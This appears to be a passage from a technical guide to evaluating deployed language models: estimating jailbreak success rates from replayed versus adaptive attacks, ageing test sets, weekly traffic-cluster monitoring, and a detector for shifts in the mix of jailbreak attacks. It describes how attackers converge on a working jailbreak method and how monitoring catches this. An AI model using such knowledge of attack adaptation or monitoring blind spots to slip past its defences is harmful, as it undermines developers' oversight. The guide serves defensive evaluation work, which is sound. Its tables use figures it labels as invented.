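Suppose the logs contain ten attack methods in equal numbers. The new model resists nine of them every time and the tenth half the time, so 5% of attacks succeed when the logs are replayed. After release, people discover that the tenth method works and tell others, until every attacker uses it. Now 50% of attacks succeed, although nobody has invented a new method and the model hasn't changed.

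This kind of convergence is plausible. Most of the attacks in the study by Piet and colleagues came from a site that ranked them by users' votes, so a newcomer would see the most popular ones first.

A larger log would only make the estimate of 5% more precise. Limits on how much more common any input can become don't help much either, because attackers make the inputs that work more common. In the example, the tenth method becomes ten times as common among attacks, and no such limit can cover a new method that appears in no log.

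Retraining the defence removes one weakness, but it also changes which method attackers will prefer next. A developer should therefore report the success rate of replayed attacks as an estimate for past attackers and give the dates of the logs. To estimate the rate for attackers who adapt, the developer needs people or models that attack the current defence, see the responses and try again. Their success rate is a lower bound on what attackers can achieve with a given number of attempts. A more patient or inventive attacker might do better, and the result applies only until the defence changes.

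### Keeping the test set current

Every item should include the date of its last user message, the model that wrote the earlier replies, the system prompt and tools in place, and the versions of the de-identification software and grader that the developer used. Without these details, the developer can't tell whether an item is out of date or unsuitable for another reason when a rate changes.

The dates allow the developer to measure ageing directly. It replays prefixes of different ages with the model currently in use and compares each result with that model's real failure rate this week. An invented set of results might be:

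| Age of the prefixes | Median error across categories |
|---|---|
| This week | 1.2× |
| One month | 1.25× |
| Three months | 1.4× |
| Six months | 1.8× |

The error of 1.2× for this week's prefixes comes from the simulated environment and chance, so only the increase above 1.2× reflects ageing. A developer willing to accept 1.5× would replace items after about three months. The developer should also plot the categories separately, because failures that involve tools may age much faster than the median.

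Changes in traffic show up much sooner in cluster shares than in failure rates. In the medication example, 100,000 turns would contain about 11 failures before the change and about 20 after it, a difference that chance could explain. Among just 1,000 conversations, the number of medication questions would rise from about 5 to about 50, which is too large an increase to be chance. The developer should therefore track cluster shares every week, using fixed cluster centres and whole weeks of traffic, and count the conversations that lie far from every centre.

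The test set works best in two parts. A core stays the same for years, so the developer can compare models and notice when a change to the product alters the results. A rotating part supplies the forecasts. If the developer replaces the oldest quarter of it each month, no item is ever more than about four months old.

When part of the test set changes, the developer should run the old model on the new items too. Suppose the old model has a failure rate of 10 per 100,000 on the old items and the new model has a rate of 11 per 100,000 on the new ones. The new model seems slightly worse. But if the old model's rate on the new items is 13 per 100,000, the new model is better and the new items are harder.

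A fixed core of private conversations is hard to keep because of retention limits and withdrawn permissions. Public conversations whose authors agreed to publication are easier to keep. They are more likely to leak into training, but their age matters less because the core is used for comparison, not forecasting. The developer can usually keep weekly cluster shares after deleting the underlying conversations if it protects the small counts.

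After some events, the developer should rebuild the test set before the next scheduled change. The limits in this table are examples, and the developer should set its own before seeing the results.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The product gains a tool or a substantially new system prompt | Rerun the core, then collect new prefixes from a limited release |
| A privacy change alters which users are eligible | Draw a new sample and compare it with the old one |
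| More than 2% of a week's conversations are far from every cluster | Cluster the traffic again and sample the new uses |
| The median forecast error exceeds 1.5× | Replay old and new prefixes under old and new settings to find the cause |
| The mix of attacks changes | Attack the current defence again and update the labelled attacks |
| A serious failure occurs that no test had caught | Build a test from the incident and look for similar situations in traffic |

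The developer can detect a change in the mix of attacks by monitoring incoming messages as a whole. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) describes a detector that does this using a model's internal representations of the messages. It signals when the pattern has shifted enough to justify recalibration, and it doesn't require information about which attacks succeeded. It doesn't classify individual messages, so people still have to read a sample of the new ones to find out what has changed.
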